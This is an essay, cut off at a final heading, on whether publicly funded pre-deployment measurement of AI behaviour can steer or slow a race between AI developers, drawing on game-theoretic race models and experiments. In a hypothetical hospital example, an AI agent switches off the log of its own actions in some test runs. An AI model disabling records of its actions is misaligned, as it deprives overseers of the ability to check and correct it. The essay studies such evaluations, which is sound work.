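# Funding the measurement of AI behaviour before deployment, and whether it can steer or slow a race

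## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI systems and choose when to release them. They compete for customers and investors. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, treat the companies' progress as a source of economic and military strength. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a system until its output looks right, without an engineer writing rules for its behaviour, so people learn what the system can do, and what it will do unprompted, mostly by testing it. The tests are new and often slow, and a developer who wants to release first has a reason to cut them short.

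Some researchers and policy writers propose that governments and charities pay to measure how AI systems behave, so that results are available before competing developers release their systems. Decisions to release, hold back or alter a system could then be based on knowledge of it instead of guesses. It is an open question whether knowing more would change the direction or speed of a race.

Two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), make a recent American version of the proposal in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*. They want Congress to fund the "science of AI", meaning research into how the systems work, how to test them and how to secure them. They also want the President to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to survey every quarter what the leading laboratories' best models can do, including models used only in-house. The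 President would also use the Act to set up voluntary agreements among the laboratories on when not to deploy models with certain capabilities.

They aim to keep the United States ahead. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, proposes much the same tracking of capabilities, so that governments know when to restrain development. That people who want to win the race and people who want to slow it both want this tracking is a reason to doubt any claim that better knowledge naturally has one effect.

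### What counts as measurement

A race is a contest in which each party gains by being first and so is tempted to sacrifice care for speed. Steering a race means changing which version of a technology people build or how they use it. Slowing it means making development or deployment happen later than it would have. Either can happen without the other. For example, a test result that leads a developer to redesign a feature over a weekend steers the technology without slowing it.

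Basic measurement is research that finds out what a technology does and how to observe it reliably, without aiming at a product. Precursor research is research that a funder deliberately pays for before a technology is in wide use, to inform decisions about that use.

An older case from face recognition shows how measurement differs from safety work, regulation and product testing. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) describes how the Gender Shades project of 2018 measured the performance of commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and three other companies, and found that it varied across genders and skin types. IBM then updated its system to reduce the disparity, which was work to make the system safer or fairer. A law against selling any system above a set disparity would be regulation. A vendor that checks whether its camera recognises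 a client's employees quickly enough at the office door is doing product testing, which concerns one sale and produces results that usually stay inside the firm.

The boundaries are not entirely sharp. Gender Shades built on a dataset and a method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had developed earlier, so an instrument developed with public money proved useful to others. Gender Shades was also not precursor research, because the products it tested were already on sale. Regulation depends on measurement too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine a model's tendencies, such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), which presupposes that somebody knows how to measure them.

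### Capability, propensity and evaluation

A system's capabilities are what it can do when pushed, and its propensities are what it tends to do when left to act. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may have the capability to produce the most productive roster but also a propensity to assign responsibilities by age or gender. A test of its skill on cases where age and gender play no part would miss that propensity.

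They also show why the two need different mathematics. The standard model for a capability, which comes from educational testing, gives the chance that a system succeeds at a task as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the system's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much and too little can both cause failure, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

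$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and the system does well only when θ is between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor *A* scales the curve so that its peak is 1.

An evaluation is a structured test of either kind of property. One item from the same paper offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A system that is too cautious takes the certain $10, and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance of $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the limits for choosing the middle option are −3 and +1, so a system can be fairly reckless and still choose well, but a little too much caution leads it to take the $10. Researchers can use many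 such items together to estimate where a system falls on the scale.

"Success" in this model means doing the task well, so somebody still has to decide which range of a tendency is acceptable in a system that could do harm. Developers in a race can advertise a high capability score because buyers want more capability, but neither a high nor a low score for risk aversion is obviously better.

The instruments for measuring propensities are very new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides rubrics and test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. One language model wrote the items, each meant to fit a particular range of a propensity, and a later model judged each item's range without seeing the intended one. The judged and intended ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and were within one step at both ends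 for 83.2%. These results test only the items and do not measure any AI system.

### Four things to measure, and which way they push

Proposals for "more measurement" tend to treat four different things as one, but the effect on a race depends heavily on which of them a funder pays for.

Feasibility is whether a technology can work at all. Evidence that it cannot work, or is decades away, makes a race less intense, and a convincing demonstration that it can work may start one.

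Hazard is how much harm the technology could do and how likely that harm is. If the harm would fall on the developer as well as everyone else, an alarming result gives the developer a reason to be careful. A reassuring result removes that reason, which is appropriate if the result is correct.

Measurement can also cover the position of rivals. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to compare the strength of countries' AI research, and Frazier and Rozenshtein expect their quarterly survey to help show how far the United States remains ahead. A leader who learns that the nearest competitor is two years behind has time for a month of extra testing, but may drop the tests if the gap turns out to be two weeks.

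Compliance means that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its research directions hardware mechanisms that could let companies or states prove they are honouring their commitments without exposing proprietary information. Without some such way to verify compliance, each party to an agreement to hold back has to trust the other's word. Verification makes cheating more likely to be detected, which deters some cheats and also gives an honest party grounds to leave the agreement if it catches the other cheating.

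One instrument can serve several of these purposes, whether or not the funder intends it. A published test of how well a model breaks into computer networks gives evidence of how dangerous the model is, but also shows competitors how far its developer has progressed. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the government may keep the answers to its survey confidential, which limits what rivals learn but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Measurement can also speed a race more directly, by giving developers a score to improve.

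### Why the market may not pay

The economic case for outside money starts from the idea of a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to withhold from those who did not pay. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues in the foreword to a collection of AI projects it wants built. Suppose a reliable test for deception in AI systems would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but no single company would pay $50 million for its own $20 million share, and each would rather wait for another to publish. A company could keep its method secret, but outsiders would then have little reason to trust the results.

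Kraprayoon (2025) argues in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that companies will fund fixes for visible failures that lose them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service. They won't fund work to understand a new model's unexpected capabilities, because it requires expensive fundamental research with little immediate commercial return.

This argument is easy to overstate, because the market does pay for some of this work. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves describe a method that Anthropic developed at its own expense for translating a model's internal processes into ordinary language. Kraprayoon expects companies to join a publicly funded research consortium because they need secure products to sell to regulated industries. The funding gap is mostly where customers can't see the failure or where the harm would fall on somebody else.

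Testing also takes time, and the first company to test carefully bears the delay alone while its competitors go on selling. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of liability and insurance for AI companies, adds that young firms fear for their survival, which probably pushes their care over rare disasters further below the efficient level. A grant can pay for the test, but it can't make up for the six weeks the test takes unless it makes the test quicker or every competitor has to wait as well. This is presumably why Frazier and Rozenshtein pair shared information with agreements not to deploy. Joint decisions about releases could break antitrust law, so they rely on a section of the Defense Production Act that gives participants a legal defence.

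### Where the idea comes from

The older half of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, given many independent powers and limited surveillance. He thought people could influence the rate at which technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He used the term "differential technological development" for the policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics before biological weapons. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they were made by countries "we identify as responsible". Quite a lot of AI measurement might be neutral in the same way.

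Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) reworked the idea in *Differential technology development* for people who fund and regulate research. They say it is of practical use only if somebody can anticipate what a technology will do and somebody can change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. Basic measurement helps people anticipate what a technology will do, but does not by itself help them change when it arrives.

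Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains in *Differential Technology Development* why it is so hard to anticipate a technology's effects. He reviews attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to encryption to blinding lasers, and finds none of the bans watertight. He also points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while it is young, but the people it will affect rarely know about it until it has become hard to change. Precursor research is meant to provide that knowledge earlier. The Institute for Progress objects that the original idea considers only the risks of new technologies and neglects the harm done by delay, for instance when vaccines arrive late.

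The direct call for governments to measure AI came from Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so continually. They predicted that without public capacity for both, private interests would exploit the gap and governments would legislate hastily after unpleasant surprises. Under their proposal, governments would test systems that any customer could buy, and would follow published research and the use of computing power for early warning, but would not seek privileged access to companies' internal work. That scheme could have warned of a trend before a model's release but could not have tested the model itself. Frazier and Rozenshtein's survey of in-house models goes much further, and anyone who wants findings about a specific system before its release probably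 has to follow their approach.

### What has to go right

The proposal works only if the instrument is ready in time, people believe its result, the result changes a decision, and rivals don't cancel the effect. A hypothetical example shows how each condition can fail.

A foundation pays for a test of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The test measures whether an agent in charge of a hospital's computers will switch off the log of its actions. Two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to sell such agents to hospitals.

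The test might need nine months of trials before anyone can say what a score means, and Alder might release its agent in six. More money might shorten the trials. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults in AI agents may appear only in real use. If so, no test before release would catch them.

Alternatively, the test is ready, and Alder's agent switches off the log in four of a hundred runs. Alder's engineers reply that the simulated hospital was crude and that the agent probably treated it as a game. Nobody can show that they are wrong, so Alder releases the agent.

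Suppose instead that everyone accepts the figure. It goes to a government office with no say over sales, while Alder's release committee works through a checklist that has no item for logs. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw that a measurement body could fail this way if it wasn't properly connected to the parts of government that make decisions. They proposed starting with small projects that answer a question some official already has.

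Finally, Alder might do everything right and postpone its release by three months to repair the fault. Meanwhile, Birch sells the hospitals an agent with the same fault. The patients are no safer, and Alder has learned that it loses customers by testing.

If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% is arbitrary, but four moderately good chances still multiply to a poor one. Funding does not affect the four conditions equally. It helps most with timing, because it pays for instruments, and it can help with belief by paying independent teams to repeat a test. It has much less influence on what a release committee does with the result, and hardly any on Birch, except where it pays for ways to check that both companies are keeping an agreement.

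Birch is a smaller obstacle to steering the race than to slowing it. If Alder loses no time by making the log impossible to switch off, and hospitals begin to ask for that feature, Birch will want to copy it.

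## What models of races predict when knowledge improves

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of rivalries like the one between Alder and Birch in the hospital example. The models leave out most of what makes companies and governments complicated, and none of them yields a forecast. They help us work out how competitors would respond to a piece of knowledge if they acted purely on their interests. That response depends a good deal on what the knowledge is about.

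### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published one of the simplest models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to build in, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner switches its system on, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the safety it chose. A disaster ruins everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead.

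They concluded that information makes the race more dangerous, whether teams learn about their rivals or about themselves. To see why, suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 2, and a team gains nothing if its rival succeeds.

If neither team knows even its own capability, a small cut in safety adds at least as much risk of disaster as it adds to the team's chance of winning. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, each does best to set its safety at half its capability. The winner's safety then averages two thirds, so the chance of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead. If it chose any more safety, the follower could win by cutting its own safety slightly further, and the two would undercut each other until the follower had no safety left to cut.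 A lead of 0.1 therefore means a 90% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 42%.

This result relies on the assumption that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version two states compete for a military technology, and state *i* wins with probability

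$$P(i\ \text{wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the two states' performance levels and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, a 73% chance when it is 10, and a 99% chance when it is 50.

Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a state can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. If two states are equally capable, know it, and again gain nothing from each other's success, their best choices lead to complete safety when *m* is 2, a 50% chance of disaster when *m* is 4, and an 80% chance when *m* is 10. When *m* is 2, luck decides so much of the outcome that cutting safety is hardly worthwhile. If *m* stays at 10 but one state has a capability lead of 1, equal to what it would lose by choosing complete safety,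 the leader keeps most of its precautions and the chance of disaster drops to about 18%.

Publishing the states' positions lowers the risk when one state is far ahead, but raises it when the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. Public knowledge therefore lowers the overall risk at low and moderate decisiveness and raises it at high decisiveness, compared with each state knowing only its own capability.

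This is a problem for proposals to compare countries' or companies' progress, because nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, because it is then clear how research capability turns into success. Much of AI development arguably fits that description. But customers can switch to a better model released six months later, which makes commercial races less decisive than a contest for a single military breakthrough.

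### Waiting in order to learn

In both of these models, the competitors choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models a race that unfolds over time, in which a state that could already use a risky technology may wait to learn more about it. The danger comes early, because the technology works before anyone understands it well.

In a hypothetical example, a state can use its technology now with a 30% chance of disaster, or wait a year and reduce the chance to 10%. During that year, its rival has a 50% chance of using the technology first, at the 30% risk. If success is worth 1, and both disaster and a rival's success are worth 0, acting now is worth 0.70 and waiting is worth 0.45. The state therefore acts now, even though it knows that waiting would make the technology safer. If the state valued a rival's success at 0.8, waiting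 would be worth 0.73, so the state would wait.

Measurement helps here if it shortens the wait. Suppose better instruments reduced risk by the same amount in three months, and the rival had only a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in that time. Even a state that gained nothing from its rival's success would then value waiting at 0.79 and hold back. This is probably the clearest case for precursor research in any of the models, because the funding produces knowledge with a delay short enough for a competitor to accept. It works only if the instruments exist before the race reaches that point.

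Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in a 2021 model by Stafford and co-authors, a larger capability gap between states raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

### Racing or pacing against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives conditions under which self-interested companies can slow down without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in the weeks after Anthropic's chief executive called for "pacing the frontier", which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match.

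Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, either stays level or grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

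Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*. They count only their own profits as lost in a disaster, so a firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would be readier to slow down than these firms are.

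The arithmetic is easiest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at some rate, and might end in disaster is worth 1 divided by the discount rate, minus the growth rate, plus the hazard. If two level firms start on the threshold and race forever, their profits grow at α−β and they live with the hazard. If they pace along the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α−β) but they face no hazard. The two values are

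$$R = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} \qquad\qquad P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

and *P* is at least as large as *R* when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. Joint pacing is worthwhile when the hazard they avoid is at least that large.

Suppose α−β is 0.2, *r* is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.12, all per year. Racing is then worth 4.55 times a firm's current annual profit. If safety advances at a quarter of the firms' top speed, pacing is worth 4.0 times that profit, so both firms would rather race. If safety advances at half of top speed, pacing is worth 5.0 times that profit, so both would rather pace. Racing and pacing are worth the same when safety advances at 0.4 of top speed (*g* = 0.4).

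That comparison is between joint outcomes. It shows what the firms would choose if they could choose together, and leaves open what one firm would do by itself. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full α of growth for every unit of capability it forgoes, because its rival does not slow with it. So racing stays an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by departing from it alone, as long as

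$$\lambda \le (1-g)\alpha$$

If α is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, a leader that slows alone loses growth worth 0.15 a year to avoid a hazard of 0.12, so it keeps racing. If both firms slowed, each would lose only 0.10 a year, which is less than the hazard. Two evenly matched firms have even less reason to slow alone, because the rival would push the frontier above the threshold anyway.

The two conditions together divide the possibilities into three regions. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the speed of safety decides which region the firms are in:

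| Speed of safety (*g*) | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.55 | 4.00 | Only racing |
| 0.50 | 4.55 | 5.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.75 | 4.55 | 6.67 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing but can still be stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, while the rival never stops racing. Slowing is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, a tiny difference but enough to make the leader race. Pacing can last if each firm expects the other to pace too, and to start racing if it sees a departure. Better knowledge of the danger doesn't create that expectation by itself.

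With a constant hazard, racing disappears once safety advances nearly as fast as capability, because both cut-offs shrink to zero as *g* approaches 1. Racing can persist if the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When safety nearly keeps up, a race increases that distance very slowly, so the danger and the profit from racing shrink together and the balance between them stays roughly the same. For the numbers above, racing remains an equilibrium for *g* close to 1 if each unit of distance adds less than about 0.03 a year to the hazard. Faster safety research still favours pacing overall, as do a higher hazard and, when the hazard grows with distance, greater patience among firms.

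### What a rival can hide

In the basic model, firms can always see each other's capabilities. Real companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks away from pacing can race unseen during the lag. By the time its rival notices, the firm leads by the lag multiplied by (1−*g*), and it keeps that lead if the rival responds by racing at the same speed.

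In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. For *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the longest lag at which neither firm gains by cheating is about 2.4 years. If being ahead matters more, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the longest tolerable lag falls to about eight months, although joint racing and joint pacing are still worth 4.55 and 5.0. Openness does not help when the hazard is too low to make pacing worthwhile, and pacing can last with any lag when the hazard is above the upper cut-off.

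Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way they mention is to station an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

This appears to contradict the earlier models, in which knowing a rival's position could be harmful, but the models differ in what competitors can do with the knowledge. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose their level of safety once, so a state that learns the race is close cannot reward its rival for being careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond to restraint with restraint. A single published ranking of laboratories resembles the first model, while continuous inspection under an agreement resembles the second and has a much better chance of slowing a race. Frazier and Rozenshtein's survey would shorten the lag to about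 three months for the government, but not for rival companies if the answers stay confidential.

### Measurement is not safety progress

In the table above, firms move from racing to pacing when safety improves faster, which means a higher *g*. This supports funding measurement only if measurement helps the people who repair faults work faster or better, because finding a fault does not fix it. Even then, a modest increase in *g* may not change what firms choose. In the worked example, raising *g* from 0.25 to 0.35 lifts the value of joint pacing from 4.0 to 4.35, still below the value of racing, 4.55.

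Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is. Measurement would be most directly useful for estimating these two quantities. Extending the example suggests what might happen if the firms didn't know them.

Let *g* be 0.5, so that joint pacing is worth 5.0, and let the hazard above the threshold be either 0.04 or 0.20 a year with equal probability. Firms that knew the hazard was 0.12, the average of the two, would prefer to pace. Firms that know only the two possible values prefer to race, because racing is worth 7.14 if the hazard is low and 3.33 if it is high, an average of 5.24. The uncertainty makes racing attractive because most of the expected profit comes from the low-hazard case. A reliable measurement would make firms prefer pacing when the hazard is high, which is half the time.

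If the hazard is instead either 0.08 or 0.16, again with an average of 0.12, racing is worth 4.70 on average, so firms that know nothing more prefer to pace. If a reliable measurement then shows that the hazard is 0.08, the value of racing rises to 5.56 and the firms prefer to race. They are better off by their own accounts, but everyone else goes from no danger to an 8% annual hazard in half of the cases. Measurement can therefore slow a race or start one, depending on what the competitors believed before they saw the result.

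Misjudging the threshold hurts the firms more than misjudging the hazard. If they pace along a line that is slightly too high, they face the full hazard of 0.12 and still grow at the slower rate, which makes their position worth only 3.1, less than under open racing. They could pause first to build a margin, but an initial pause of a little over a year would wipe out the advantage of pacing over racing. To keep firms interested in pacing, someone therefore has to locate the threshold fairly precisely before the danger has ever occurred. Experiments have tested how people play games with an uncertain threshold, but in this model both firms know where it is.

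### Better safety research and faster racing

The economist Li Gan has written several related papers on pacing that include safety research in the model as an activity that uses compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs on). The papers share one base model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The model's numbers come mainly from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, AI developed at full speed goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Many people would reject that figure, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10%.

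*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger. Each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds but keeps all of the benefit of arriving earlier. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard (hazard added up over the whole period). Under a common rule chosen to maximise the three laboratories' joint value, the threshold would be 0.0025, and the prize accounts for most of the gap.

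In this model, making safety research more productive leads the laboratories to race faster. Suppose a month of safety research becomes 25% more productive, perhaps because better instruments let researchers see sooner which methods work. If the laboratories did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. In the model, then, funding such improvements makes catastrophe less likely but also speeds up the race.

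Bad news can also speed up the race. If safety research is a quarter less productive than the baseline, a month of delay adds too little protection to be worthwhile for any one laboratory, so the laboratories move 95% of their compute into capability research.

The laboratories respond in this way because they choose their own speed. Gan makes the same point about the White House accord of September 2026, whose audits might make AI safer but do not reduce what each signatory stands to gain from speeding up. If one laboratory slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If the rule holds all three laboratories to that pace, the chance falls to 6%. These results depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it were below about 12%, no level of competition for the prize would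 reproduce the race that the model starts from.

Measurement has a more favourable role in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which considers a regulator who makes two promises. The first is to keep the monthly hazard at or below a ceiling, here about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could otherwise overtake. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

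The most capable model in the scenario has a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve that hazard nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all compute on safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises.

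Gan also finds a policy that works whenever productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the original development path. Repeating the path takes little from customers because installed compute keeps growing during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the companion paper on agreements between countries, makes the same assumption about compute. To keep both promises, a regulator who can rule out only productivity below 69% has to take 13% of five years' worth of services from customers, while one who can rule out anything below the assumed value takes only 4.1%. Here a measurement makes it possible to promise a year's delay and reduces what customers lose. But the model assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, and it represents the rival only as a fixed 12 months, so the fourth condition from the hospital example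 holds by assumption.

A third paper gives funders a reason to hesitate before prioritising measurement of the productivity of safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that commits to fixed shares of compute before knowing which of 13 versions of safety research is the true one. In the main case, choosing without this knowledge raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed regulator's choice. Finding out whether safety research is weakly productive leaves that worst-case gap at 5.9 points, while finding out whether safety work also advances capability reduces it to zero.

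Productivity hardly matters in this case because the regulator would choose nearly the same shares either way. But if safety work also speeds up capability research, it costs customers less than it seems to, and an informed regulator would choose more of it. Gan warns that the exercise assumes knowledge is free and perfect, and that it doesn't estimate the value of measuring productivity in general. The two papers are compatible because a regulator who promises a particular level of danger needs to know how well safety research works, while one who only sets a budget may not. A funder should ask which decision a measurement would change before paying for it.

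### Speed as a source of clarity

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that ambiguity is the danger in an AI race, and that faster development is the cure.

The models give the first half of this argument a fair amount of support. Unless a race is highly decisive, states that can't see each other's capabilities run a greater risk than states that can. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. And firms that don't know the hazard is high may race when they would prefer to pace if they knew. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, ignorance keeps the teams careful, and in the example with hazards of 0.08 and 0.16, it keeps the firms pacing.

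Faster development is a doubtful way to reduce uncertainty. It does settle some questions, since building a working system proves that it is feasible, and a country that pulls far ahead may feel able to take more care. But a rival can speed up too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two level firms that both race at top speed stay level, and only their distance above the safety threshold changes. They do learn how dangerous the technology is, but by being exposed to it. In the waiting example, acting early ends the uncertainty but carries a 30% chance of disaster, which a year of study would have reduced to 10%.

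Measurement could provide some of the knowledge that countries would gain by building more capable AI systems, without their having to build them. A country can test how dangerous its existing systems are, and two countries that admit each other's inspectors can learn how far apart they are in the race. Measurement is a poorer substitute for building when the questions are about systems that don't exist yet, and a rival can dismiss a test result more easily than a working product.

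The largest difficulty is that a government can speed up its own development alone, but it can't measure a rival's hidden systems without good spies or the rival's consent. This may be why speed appeals to governments that don't trust each other. Funders can pay to develop tools for mutual inspection, so that the tools are ready if both sides ever want them.

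## Experiments and field data on how competitors behave

Researchers have tested whether real competitors behave as the models assume by paying people to play simplified games and by studying scientists who compete to publish first. In the games, researchers control what each player knows, so they can see whether better knowledge changes players' choices. The records of scientists contain less information about what each person knew, but they cover professionals with careers at stake.

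### A race with a known risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each player acted as a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won £2, or £1 in a tie.

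Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players knew the maximum from the start and saw both sides' choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round.

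The maximum greatly affected how much players could expect to earn. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about £1.18 each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect £1.22 each if the maximum was 10%, but only 54p if it was 60% and 14p if it was 90%.

Players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered this comparison before collecting any data, so it is the study's firmest result. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

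When the maximum risk was 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that a higher known risk restrains people somewhat. This evidence is weaker because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, after players had behaved differently from their original model's predictions, and because South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference is statistically significant in simple comparisons of the averages, but not in regressions that adjust for nationality and for the influence of paired players on each other.

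The game's rules partly explain why a 90% risk had so little effect. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player could expect 14p from doing the same and 11p from always choosing Safe. Choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on raised this to about 33p, because a player who finished half a step behind had no chance of a setback. Finishing behind doesn't protect a company from a disaster that also harms the losers.

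### What the rival did, and who was ahead

The experiment's other findings are exploratory: Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the registered comparisons had failed. In their main regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in a separate analysis that allowed for each pair's overall tendency towards Unsafe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that favoured Unsafe throughout.

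The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all players also links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe choices.

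A player's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict Unsafe choices. The player's opening move modestly predicted them, with those who began with Unsafe choosing it more often later. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these are all associations, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

If players do respond to their rivals, letting competitors see each other's conduct can help or hurt, because seeing a rival play Safe encourages restraint and seeing one play Unsafe discourages it. Every pair in this experiment could see everything, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the moves would have made players more careful.

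### How precisely people must locate a danger

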